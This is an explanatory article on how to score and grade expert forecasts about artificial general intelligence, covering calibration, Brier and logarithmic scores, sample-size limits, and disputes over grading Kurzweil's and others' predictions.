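# Checking expert predictions about artificial general intelligence

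## Calibration and how forecasts are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can, though researchers dispute where the threshold lies. People in the field have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s and 1960s. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, includes both.

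Recent dates given for the arrival of AGI differ by decades. In a spring 2026 panel survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happens. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

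There is no agreed way to score AI forecasts. One unofficial attempt, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), listed eleven prominent forecasts in September 2026, of which five had a verdict and one had come true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has only two categories, falsified and open, so it cannot record a forecast as correct. Benaich's report includes grades for its own predictions, and Lee reports that two of the previous year's ten were marked right, five partly right and three wrong. Such tallies depend heavily on which forecasts the compiler picked. They also leave out how sure each forecaster was, which most of the technical work on scoring forecasts tries to measure.

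### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Suppose a forecaster gives ten future events a 90% probability each and ten others a 20% probability each, and we later learn which of them happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 20 | 9 | 45% |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of the events they give a 90% probability will happen. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the 20% group and too confident on the other. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The forecaster shows some discrimination, since events in the other group came true far more often than those in the 20% group. The base rate is the frequency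 of the event over the whole set, here 45%.

Plotting observed frequency against stated probability gives a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The 20% forecasts are on it, at (0.2, 0.2), while the 90% forecasts are below it, at (0.9, 0.7). A point below the diagonal means the events happened less often than the forecaster said they would. Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, published an early table comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, using 85 rain forecasts. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had given rain a probability of 80% or more.

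Real forecasters use many more than two probabilities, so an analyst usually has to sort the forecasts into bins before drawing the curve, and the choice of bins can change the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. Using nine, ten or eleven bins produced drastically different curves from the same data. The paper proposes an algorithm that chooses the bins, on the assumption that events given a higher probability should not happen less often. A curve drawn from a few dozen AI forecasts with hand-picked bins therefore deserves some suspicion.

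### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

To compare forecasters one needs a number. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the example, each of the seven successes at 90% adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each of the three failures adds 0.81. In the 20% group, the two events that happened add 0.64 each and the eight that did not add 0.04 each. The total is 4.10, and dividing by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.205. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Brier's original formula, which some researchers still use, adds the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no". This doubles every score, so the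 same forecaster would get 0.41.

Brier was trying to solve a practical problem. Under the scoring systems of the time, weather forecasters could do better by "playing the system" than by stating what they thought would happen. Squaring the gaps removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$
$$=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

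The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is smallest when $p=q$, so the honest answer gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other answer has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp.

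Reasonable-looking rules can fail this test. If the penalty is the distance between $p$ and $y$ instead of its square, someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Counting right and wrong calls, as the web tallies do, is less harmful but still not strictly proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the score then depends only on which side of 50% the forecast was on, so a forecaster has no reason to distinguish 60% from 99%.

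The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. The penalty is $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it does not. With natural logarithms, the twenty forecasts average 0.632, compared with 0.693 for saying 50% every time. The two rules differ sharply near certainty. If the forecaster had said 100% instead of 90%, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.205 to 0.230, still better than saying 50% every time, but the logarithmic score would have become infinite the first time one of those events did not happen.

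Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer logarithmic rules for forecasts of rare catastrophes, partly for this reason and partly because these rules distinguish better between very small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier penalties are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, which is a good reason to choose a rule before the results are in.

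### Splitting the Brier score

A score of 0.205 could come from a cautious forecaster on hard questions or a reckless one on easy questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the number apart. Put the forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts at probability $p_k$, of which a fraction $o_k$ come true, and write $\bar o$ for the base rate. Then

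$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

In the twenty forecasts, the 90% group has an observed frequency of 70%, a miss of 0.2, and the 20% group has an observed frequency of 20%, a miss of 0. The average of the squared misses is 0.020, which is the miscalibration. Both observed frequencies are 0.25 away from the base rate of 45%, so discrimination is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. Base-rate uncertainty is $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.2475$. Together these give $0.020 - 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.205$, the same score as before. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score can be split in this way.

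The vocabulary is confusing because "resolution" has two meanings. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts, Murphy named the parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and much of the technical literature still uses "resolution" for what is called "discrimination" here. On forecasting websites, "resolution" is the official decision on how a question turned out, and the "resolution criteria" are the written conditions for that decision.

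Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the events. It is also the score, 0.2475, that anyone would have got by answering 45% to all twenty questions. A forecast like that "is calibrated but does not discriminate at all", in the words of *Calibration in Context* (2026). Its calibration curve is a single point exactly on the diagonal, and it gives a listener no idea which of the twenty events to prepare for. Good calibration alone is therefore a weak recommendation. (Strictly, nobody knows the base rate of a set of future events in advance. Brier's suggestion for a forecaster with no skill was to use the best estimate from past records.)

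A forecaster does better than the base rate only if discrimination is larger than miscalibration, and overconfidence in a small share of forecasts can be enough to prevent this. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructed a case with six equally common types of event whose true probabilities run from 5% to 55% in steps of ten points. The forecaster gives the true probability for five of the types but says 100% for the one that is really 55%. Miscalibration is 0.034 and discrimination is 0.029, so the forecaster would have scored better by giving the base rate of 30% every time, even though only a sixth of the forecasts were overconfident.

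Similarly, the European weather centre's forecasting system, which Dimitriadis and colleagues describe as world-leading, scored 0.266 on rain forecasts for Niamey, worse than the 0.244 of a constant base-rate forecast. A rival method based on past climate records scored 0.234. The European system was better than this rival at telling wet days from dry ones, with a discrimination of 0.044 against 0.032, but it scored worse overall because its probabilities didn't match how often it rained, giving a miscalibration of 0.066.

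Miscalibration is the easier fault to correct. If a forecaster's "90%" is known to mean 70%, readers can substitute 70%, which lowers the score in the worked example from 0.205 to 0.185. No such adjustment exists for a forecaster who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Calibration and overall accuracy can rank forecasters in opposite orders. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had several AI models from 2025 forecast about 1,500 real events. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with a miscalibration of 0.015 against 0.018. But its Brier score was worse, 0.155 against 0.149, because it was less able to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

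### How many forecasts it takes

Large sets of scored forecasts come from forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and question platforms. In a tournament, contestants give probabilities for the same list of future events, and the organisers score them afterwards. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of high accuracy in these tournaments. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Question platforms publish questions for anyone to answer and score the forecasts. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

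Even a decent-sized record contains a lot of luck. Take the ten forecasts at 90%, of which seven came true. That looks like overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would sometimes do as badly. If each event really has a 90% chance and the events are independent, the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten successes are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, so

$$P(\text{7 or fewer of 10}) = 1 - 0.194 - 0.387 - 0.349 = 0.07$$

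A calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions at 90% confidence has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right and looking overconfident. A forecaster whose "90%" events happen only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right and looking calibrated. Both errors are much less likely with a hundred predictions, where a calibrated forecaster would get seventy or fewer right less than once in a million tries.

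Small samples also inflate the miscalibration term. In groups of ten, observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by chance, and the formula counts that difference as error. Even a perfectly calibrated person making these twenty forecasts would score about 0.0125 on average. Siegert gives a correction, due to Ferro and Fricker, that subtracts an estimate of the chance part. In the example, it lowers miscalibration from 0.020 to −0.0006, which is effectively zero, so these forecasts are at best weak evidence of overconfidence. Because of the same chance variation, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw bands around the diagonal of a calibration curve to show how far a calibrated forecaster's points could fall from it by luck.

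It takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and others whose answers contain random error. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still got a better average score than the perfect one about 24% of the time. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference in fewer than half of the runs. The simulation assumed that the questions were independent. Real questions often share causes, in which case the same number of questions provides less information.

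FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a great one. Bosse and colleagues explain that so many are needed because a forecast is a probability, while each question has only one yes-or-no outcome. Large tournaments make the problem worse because, with many contestants, someone is bound to be lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, showed that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of its most accurate entrants.

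Calibration can only be measured over a set of forecasts, and AGI will arrive at most once. If an expert gives something a 90% chance and it does not happen, the expert may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in ten such events should fail to happen. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The outcome does produce a Brier or logarithmic score, but there is no way to tell how much of that score is due to judgement and how much to luck. Polling more people does not solve this problem. If a thousand experts give probabilities for AGI by 2040, their forecasts all share one outcome, so the observed frequency for the whole group can only be 0% or 100%. Any evidence about how well calibrated those experts are has to come from other questions they have answered.

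## What counts as a prediction

Measuring calibration requires a list of probabilities and a record of what happened. Experts on AI rarely give probabilities. They make their predictions in interviews, blog posts and company announcements, and years later someone else has to decide what the predictions meant and whether they came true. The same expert's record can look excellent or poor depending on those decisions.

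A statement needs an event, a deadline, a probability and a way to check the outcome before anyone can score it. Aidan McLau, an AI developer, came close to supplying all four in 2024. McLau thought it likely ("p=.6") that during 2025 an OpenAI o-series model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Jessica Taylor quotes this prediction in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of such claims, and marks it false, which gives it a Brier penalty of 0.36.

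The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance that AGI would exist by the end of 2028. Critch defined AGI as AI that can replace people, at lower cost, in the "power-weighted majority of human jobs". The prediction has a clear probability and deadline, but the event is ambiguous. Two people in 2029 could agree on every fact about the economy and still disagree about whether Critch was right, because they weighted the jobs differently.

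Decision analysts have a quick test for whether an event is clear enough to forecast. Ronald Howard, who helped found their field at Stanford University in the 1960s, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but will not guess at what a question means. An event passes if the clairvoyant could answer at once, without asking what you meant. Critch's forecast fails, while one by Guive Assadi in the same collection nearly passes. Assadi gave less than a 30% chance that US unemployment would be above 10% for any six-month span in the next five years. The clairvoyant might ask whether Assadi meant the official rate, and whether it had to stay above 10% in every one of the six months, but would have little else to ask.

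A prediction can also pass the test by naming a judge. Two people in Taylor's collection bet $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any "interesting math research" by the end of 2030, and agreed that the mathematician Daniel Litt will decide. A clairvoyant could settle the bet by knowing what Litt will say, without knowing what "interesting" means.

### Words in place of numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told Kent that he had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

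In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed fixed meanings for expressions of probability. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points; "probable" about 75%, give or take 12; and "probably not" about 30%, give or take 10. He kept "possible" for events whose odds the analysts could not estimate.

People who talk about AI haven't agreed on what probabilities words like "probably" stand for, so a grader who wants a probability has to supply it. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". On Kent's scale, "probably" means 63% to 87%. 2025 ended without such an AI, so the Brier penalty was between 0.40 and 0.76. AI Forecast Ledger lists the claim as missed, as it would have if Musk had been certain.

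Betting odds are more exact than words, but they give only a limit. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, bet Litt at 3 to 1 that within five years AI would be able to write number-theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a cost of no more than $100,000 each. If Besiroglu stands to win three times the stake, the expected gain for each dollar staked is

$$3p-(1-p) = 4p-1$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 25%. Someone who takes the bet might believe 30% or 95%.

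### Statements that are hard to classify

The most common hedge is "could". The careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that, on recent trends, "we could reach AI models with beyond-human reasoning abilities" by 2028. Taken literally, this means only that the chance is above zero, so it would still be true if no such model appeared. A grader who reads it as "we probably will" attributes to the charity a forecast it didn't make.

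A grader can deal with a vague deadline by choosing a specific date and publishing that choice before the date arrives. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that "maybe" AI could help to cure all disease "within the next decade or so". Taylor lists the deadline as 2035, but 2037 would be just as reasonable. The "maybe" is a bigger problem because it doesn't give a probability.

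A scenario describes a chain of events. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) treats scenarios as a kind of conditional prediction, in which certain outcomes follow if the conditions hold. One example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is cheap to run and easy to copy. Detailed scenarios with dates, such as *AI 2027*, are harder to grade because each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. If ten independent details each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. It would be unfair to call the whole scenario wrong because one detail failed, so the grader has to score each detail separately, and can do so properly only if the scenario gives a probability for each.

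The usual practice is to score a conditional prediction if its condition comes true and cancel it otherwise. The research group METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, wrote in 2025 that if the trend of the previous six years continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. But if the trend continues, the prediction follows almost by arithmetic, and if it stops, there is nothing to score. The uncertain part is whether the trend will continue, and the prediction includes no probability for that.

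Companies often mix targets with forecasts. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was working on coding agents and that he "would guess" AI would write most of the code for those efforts within 12 to 18 months. His guess is a forecast, but an unusual one because he runs the company and can influence the result. A target alone isn't a forecast, since managers may sensibly set a goal that they have a 30% chance of reaching. Missing that goal isn't evidence about their calibration. An outsider can still use the share of past targets a company has reached as a base rate for the next one.

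Some predictions are also sales talk. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in 2025 that by the end of 2026 "we basically have" AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons". A claim can be scored even if the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, though "infinitely long" makes this one very hard to score. But the motive changes what the score means. Proper scoring rules reward people for saying what they believe, and someone trying to win customers has other incentives. Listeners can therefore use a poor score to judge how far to trust such announcements, but they can learn little from it about what the speaker privately expected.

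### Grading Ray Kurzweil

The best-documented disagreement between graders is over the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting rapid technological change. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 in dozens of flat statements, such as "Individuals primarily use portable computers". The statements had a date but no probabilities, and whether many of them came true depended on the meaning of words like "most" and "commonly".

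In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book. He graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and gave his success rate as 86%. Earlier that year, he had counted only 108 predictions in it and called 102 correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010).

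Kurzweil took each statement in turn, explained what he had meant and listed products that fitted. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also marked as correct a prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing, among other evidence, jackets with hidden pockets for gadgets. He called the claim that people typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies "essentially correct", partly because he counted a printer on the desk and because new chips contain several processors.

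A good way to test any generous reading of a prediction is to ask whether, on that reading, the prediction was already true when it was made. John Rennie did this in his IEEE Spectrum article with Kurzweil's claim, from a 2005 talk, that computers would "disappear" into clothing and the environment by 2010. The prediction can be counted as true if smartphones and tablets qualify, but people could already buy smartphones in 2005, so on this reading it was true when Kurzweil made it.

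Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check and described its design in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Armstrong allowed two extra years, so a statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. The volunteers had to decide for themselves what words like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999. Armstrong told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements or mark him down for stating the obvious.

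The assessors made 531 assessments. One person rated all 172 statements and another rated only ten. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) lists 146 assessments as true, 82 as weakly true, 58 as undecided, 73 as weakly false and 172 as false. True and weakly true together make up 43% (the paper reports 42% because it adds two rounded figures). A separate group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, could choose which statements to rate and gave harsher ratings. *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports their results.

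| Grader | Statements in the book | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 43% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Leniency about dates explains little of the gap. The 12 predictions Kurzweil rated "essentially correct" were ones he expected to come true within a year or two, and Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two years of leeway. Without those 12, Kurzweil's figure would still be 78%. Most of the difference must come from how the graders read the words, what they knew about the technology of the time, and how they separated one prediction from the next.

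How a grader divides a prediction into statements can change its score substantially. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer reported marking the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. The prediction scores 50% if it is counted as two statements but is wrong if it is counted as one. If predictions each have three independent parts, and each part has an 80% chance of being right, a grader will on average find 80% of the parts correct but only 51% of the whole predictions.

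The success rate depends on which of the volunteers' answers are counted. It is 27% if only "true" counts, 43% if "weakly true" also counts, and 48% if undecided answers are then excluded. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, but they admitted that hindsight makes it very hard to judge how surprising the statements were in 1999. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's assessment of his own record, which seems right. The volunteers' instructions disfavored vague statements, but "no benefit of the doubt" is a reasonable rule for a grader, and judging by his own examples, Kurzweil gave himself a great deal of leeway.

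Kurzweil's 2019 predictions from the book did worse when the exercise was repeated. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* quotes results from 34 assessors, who rated up to 105 statements each and found 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false.

Kurzweil made one forecast with much tighter terms. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and the two men negotiated detailed rules for it. Kurzweil accepts that he would lose the bet if a computer first passed in 2033, but argues that his view of the future would still have been "essentially correct", since Kapor's doubts were about centuries, not four years. This is a fair point about which man understood the technology better, but it doesn't help measure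 Kurzweil's calibration, because a forecast that still counts as correct when it is four years late has no definite deadline.

### Turning loose statements into dates

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of timeline for human-level AI. To compare these timelines, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some people had predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one. He left their dates unchanged, reasoning that there were few predictions of either kind and about the same number of each.

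Phrases such as "within thirty years" needed a judgement call, since they could describe a range or an end date. If someone said it in 1970, the predicted date would be 1985 if read as the midpoint of a range, or 2000 if read as an end date. The choice could affect the paper's best-known result, that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. If Armstrong read the phrase as a range, a prediction of "within forty years" would count as 20 years ahead, in the middle of that band.

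About a third of the predictions, 34 of the 95, fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They also found that gaps of fifty years between experts were common. This is their strongest finding, since it hardly depends on how anyone interprets the wording of a prediction or on when AI arrives. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one is off by 25 years or more.

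Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, because the predictions of 62 experts looked almost identical to those of 33 non-experts. This comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, on the website of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have columns for how people had reached their predictions, and one of these, "expert authority", seems to have meant that they relied on expert intuition without further argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the label.

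They had therefore compared predictions based on expert intuition with predictions based on something else. Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and two other researchers appeared in both groups. Meanwhile, Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in their 2014 paper, with a spread of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters into four groups, using an edited version of the same database. For Grace's correction, Armstrong calculated how far into the future each group's predictions fell.

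| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong warned, but the groups no longer look alike. People who work on AGI expect it soonest. They may know more than the others, or they may have chosen the work because they believed it would succeed soon, and the predicted dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

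### Which predictions make the list

Checkers also have to choose which predictions to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's policy is to log "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be extreme. The four predictions it graded as misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. It graded one other prediction as a hit. Five verdicts on five different people are too few to support much of a conclusion, however the predictions were chosen.

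A prediction can also have more than one meaning. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that within five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists" and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger added this prediction to its list in June 2026, when it was already well known that radiologists still had jobs. It graded the claim on employment, citing a rise in the number of US radiologists from 30,723 to 36,024. That is a fair test of Hinton's advice about training, but "do better" could also mean reading scans more accurately, which would need different evidence and might lead to a different verdict. The site reports that two AI models checked the verdict independently and agreed, which shows that the grading rule was easy to apply but leaves open whether it was the right rule.

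For the single hit, the site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, with predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. When Yudkowsky agreed the terms of a bet about this with another researcher, Paul Christiano, in 2022, he gave it a chance of more than 16% and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Yudkowsky's estimate was closer, but he had not said that it would happen.

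Other lists select predictions by their outcome. Boys Who Cried AI includes predictions whose date has passed, and its *Methodology & scope* describes these as cases where events have refuted the predictor or the predictor has retracted the claim. A prediction that came true on time has no obvious place in such a list. Memory can unintentionally have a similar effect. Suppose an expert makes 100 predictions at 70% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, so that 30 of them fail. If people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, a later collector will find 15 failures and 7 successes, and report that the expert was right 32% of the time.

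When a blogger picked out seven of Kurzweil's 2009 predictions as wrong, Kurzweil complained, with some justification, that the choice was selective. Taylor admits to using a convenience sample, and notes that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two are more likely than others to expect rapid progress.

The choice of predictions can also inflate a success rate. In a review of futurists' records, Luu credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100% accuracy, achieved mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones. This takes some skill, but it is not comparable with 50% accuracy on claims that nobody else would make. Armstrong's rule of not penalising triviality causes the same problem, since his instructions give "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. A success rate means little unless it is compared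 with what someone without any special insight would have scored on the same list.

### Strict grading, charitable grading and rules fixed in advance

A strict grader who accepts only statements with all four parts will have very few left. By a rough count, Taylor's collection has about seventy predictions from 2025 about later years, and only about a dozen give a probability, a median date or betting odds. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* reports a similar problem with 65 expert predictions about AI and law for 2025. The team split them into 141 claims, many so vague that they could hardly turn out wrong, and found no probabilities, definite deadlines or criteria for checking them.

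The few statements clear enough to score may also be a biased sample. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes that tasks which are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI systems. Someone who scores only clear statements may therefore be testing forecasts about the areas where AI is improving fastest.

Charitable grading keeps more of what experts say, but it lets the grader choose the result, as Kurzweil's 86% shows. Armstrong and Sotala recommend a middle course: looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could refute, without trying to strengthen or weaken it. They also suggest grading without knowing who made the prediction, or at least imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury. This is good advice but hard to follow once the outcome is known, because hindsight makes one reading look obvious, so it is better to settle the interpretation beforehand.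 Of the two extremes, strict grading is safer for measuring calibration, because a small sample of honestly graded predictions can at least be enlarged later.

The State of AI Report (2026) comes closer to this than most. Each year's edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording afterwards. The following edition grades them and gives a reason for every verdict. Because the full list is public, the authors cannot leave out the ones that failed. They also hold predictions to their deadlines. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later and did not change the grade when it came true by 2022.

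The forecasters still grade themselves, and they count a prediction as "partial" if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 67% if they count as hits.

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count as 0 | As a half | As 1 |
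|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| 2025 only | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The range is moderate over eight years, but for the 2025 predictions it is so wide that the year could rank among the report's worst or its best. The report gives both the strict figure and the one with half credit for partials, and advises readers to treat partials with suspicion.

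Half credit would cause a subtler problem if the predictions had probabilities, which the report's format does not require. Suppose a forecaster expects a full hit with probability 40%, a partial with 40% and a miss with 20%. The honest probability of the event is 40%. But if a partial counts as 0.5 in the Brier formula, the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the average grade, which is

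$$0.4\times 1+0.4\times 0.5+0.2\times 0=0.6$$

The number would no longer be the probability of an event. It is cleaner to ask two questions, one with the exact threshold and one with a looser one, and score each as yes or no.

In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed all ten predictions as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

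| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: on track | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: possible by December |
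| Making games | Make a passable visual novel: probably done | Make an outstanding text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper that could get into a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra wrote these forecasts down beforehand, with probabilities, a deadline and a good deal of detail, but they still needed interpretation. For the birthday party forecast, Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that one probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol but settled on "unclear", partly because an AI might be able to organise one if somebody spent more on it than a children's party is worth. A clairvoyant would have had to ask whether the forecast was about what AI had done or what it could do.

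The forecast about a mathematics paper was harder to judge. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Cotra at first announced that AI had passed this milestone. But the forecast said "from scratch, write a paper", and several people replied that AI agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write one on their own. Cotra decided that the wording was ambiguous, but that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

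Cotra had given the event only a 20% chance, so her reading counts against her own forecast and is hard to call self-serving. Suppose that by the end of the year AI has managed all five easier tasks and none of the other four harder ones. Her Brier score for the ten forecasts would be 0.04 if the mathematics paper counts as a no and 0.10 if it counts as a yes.

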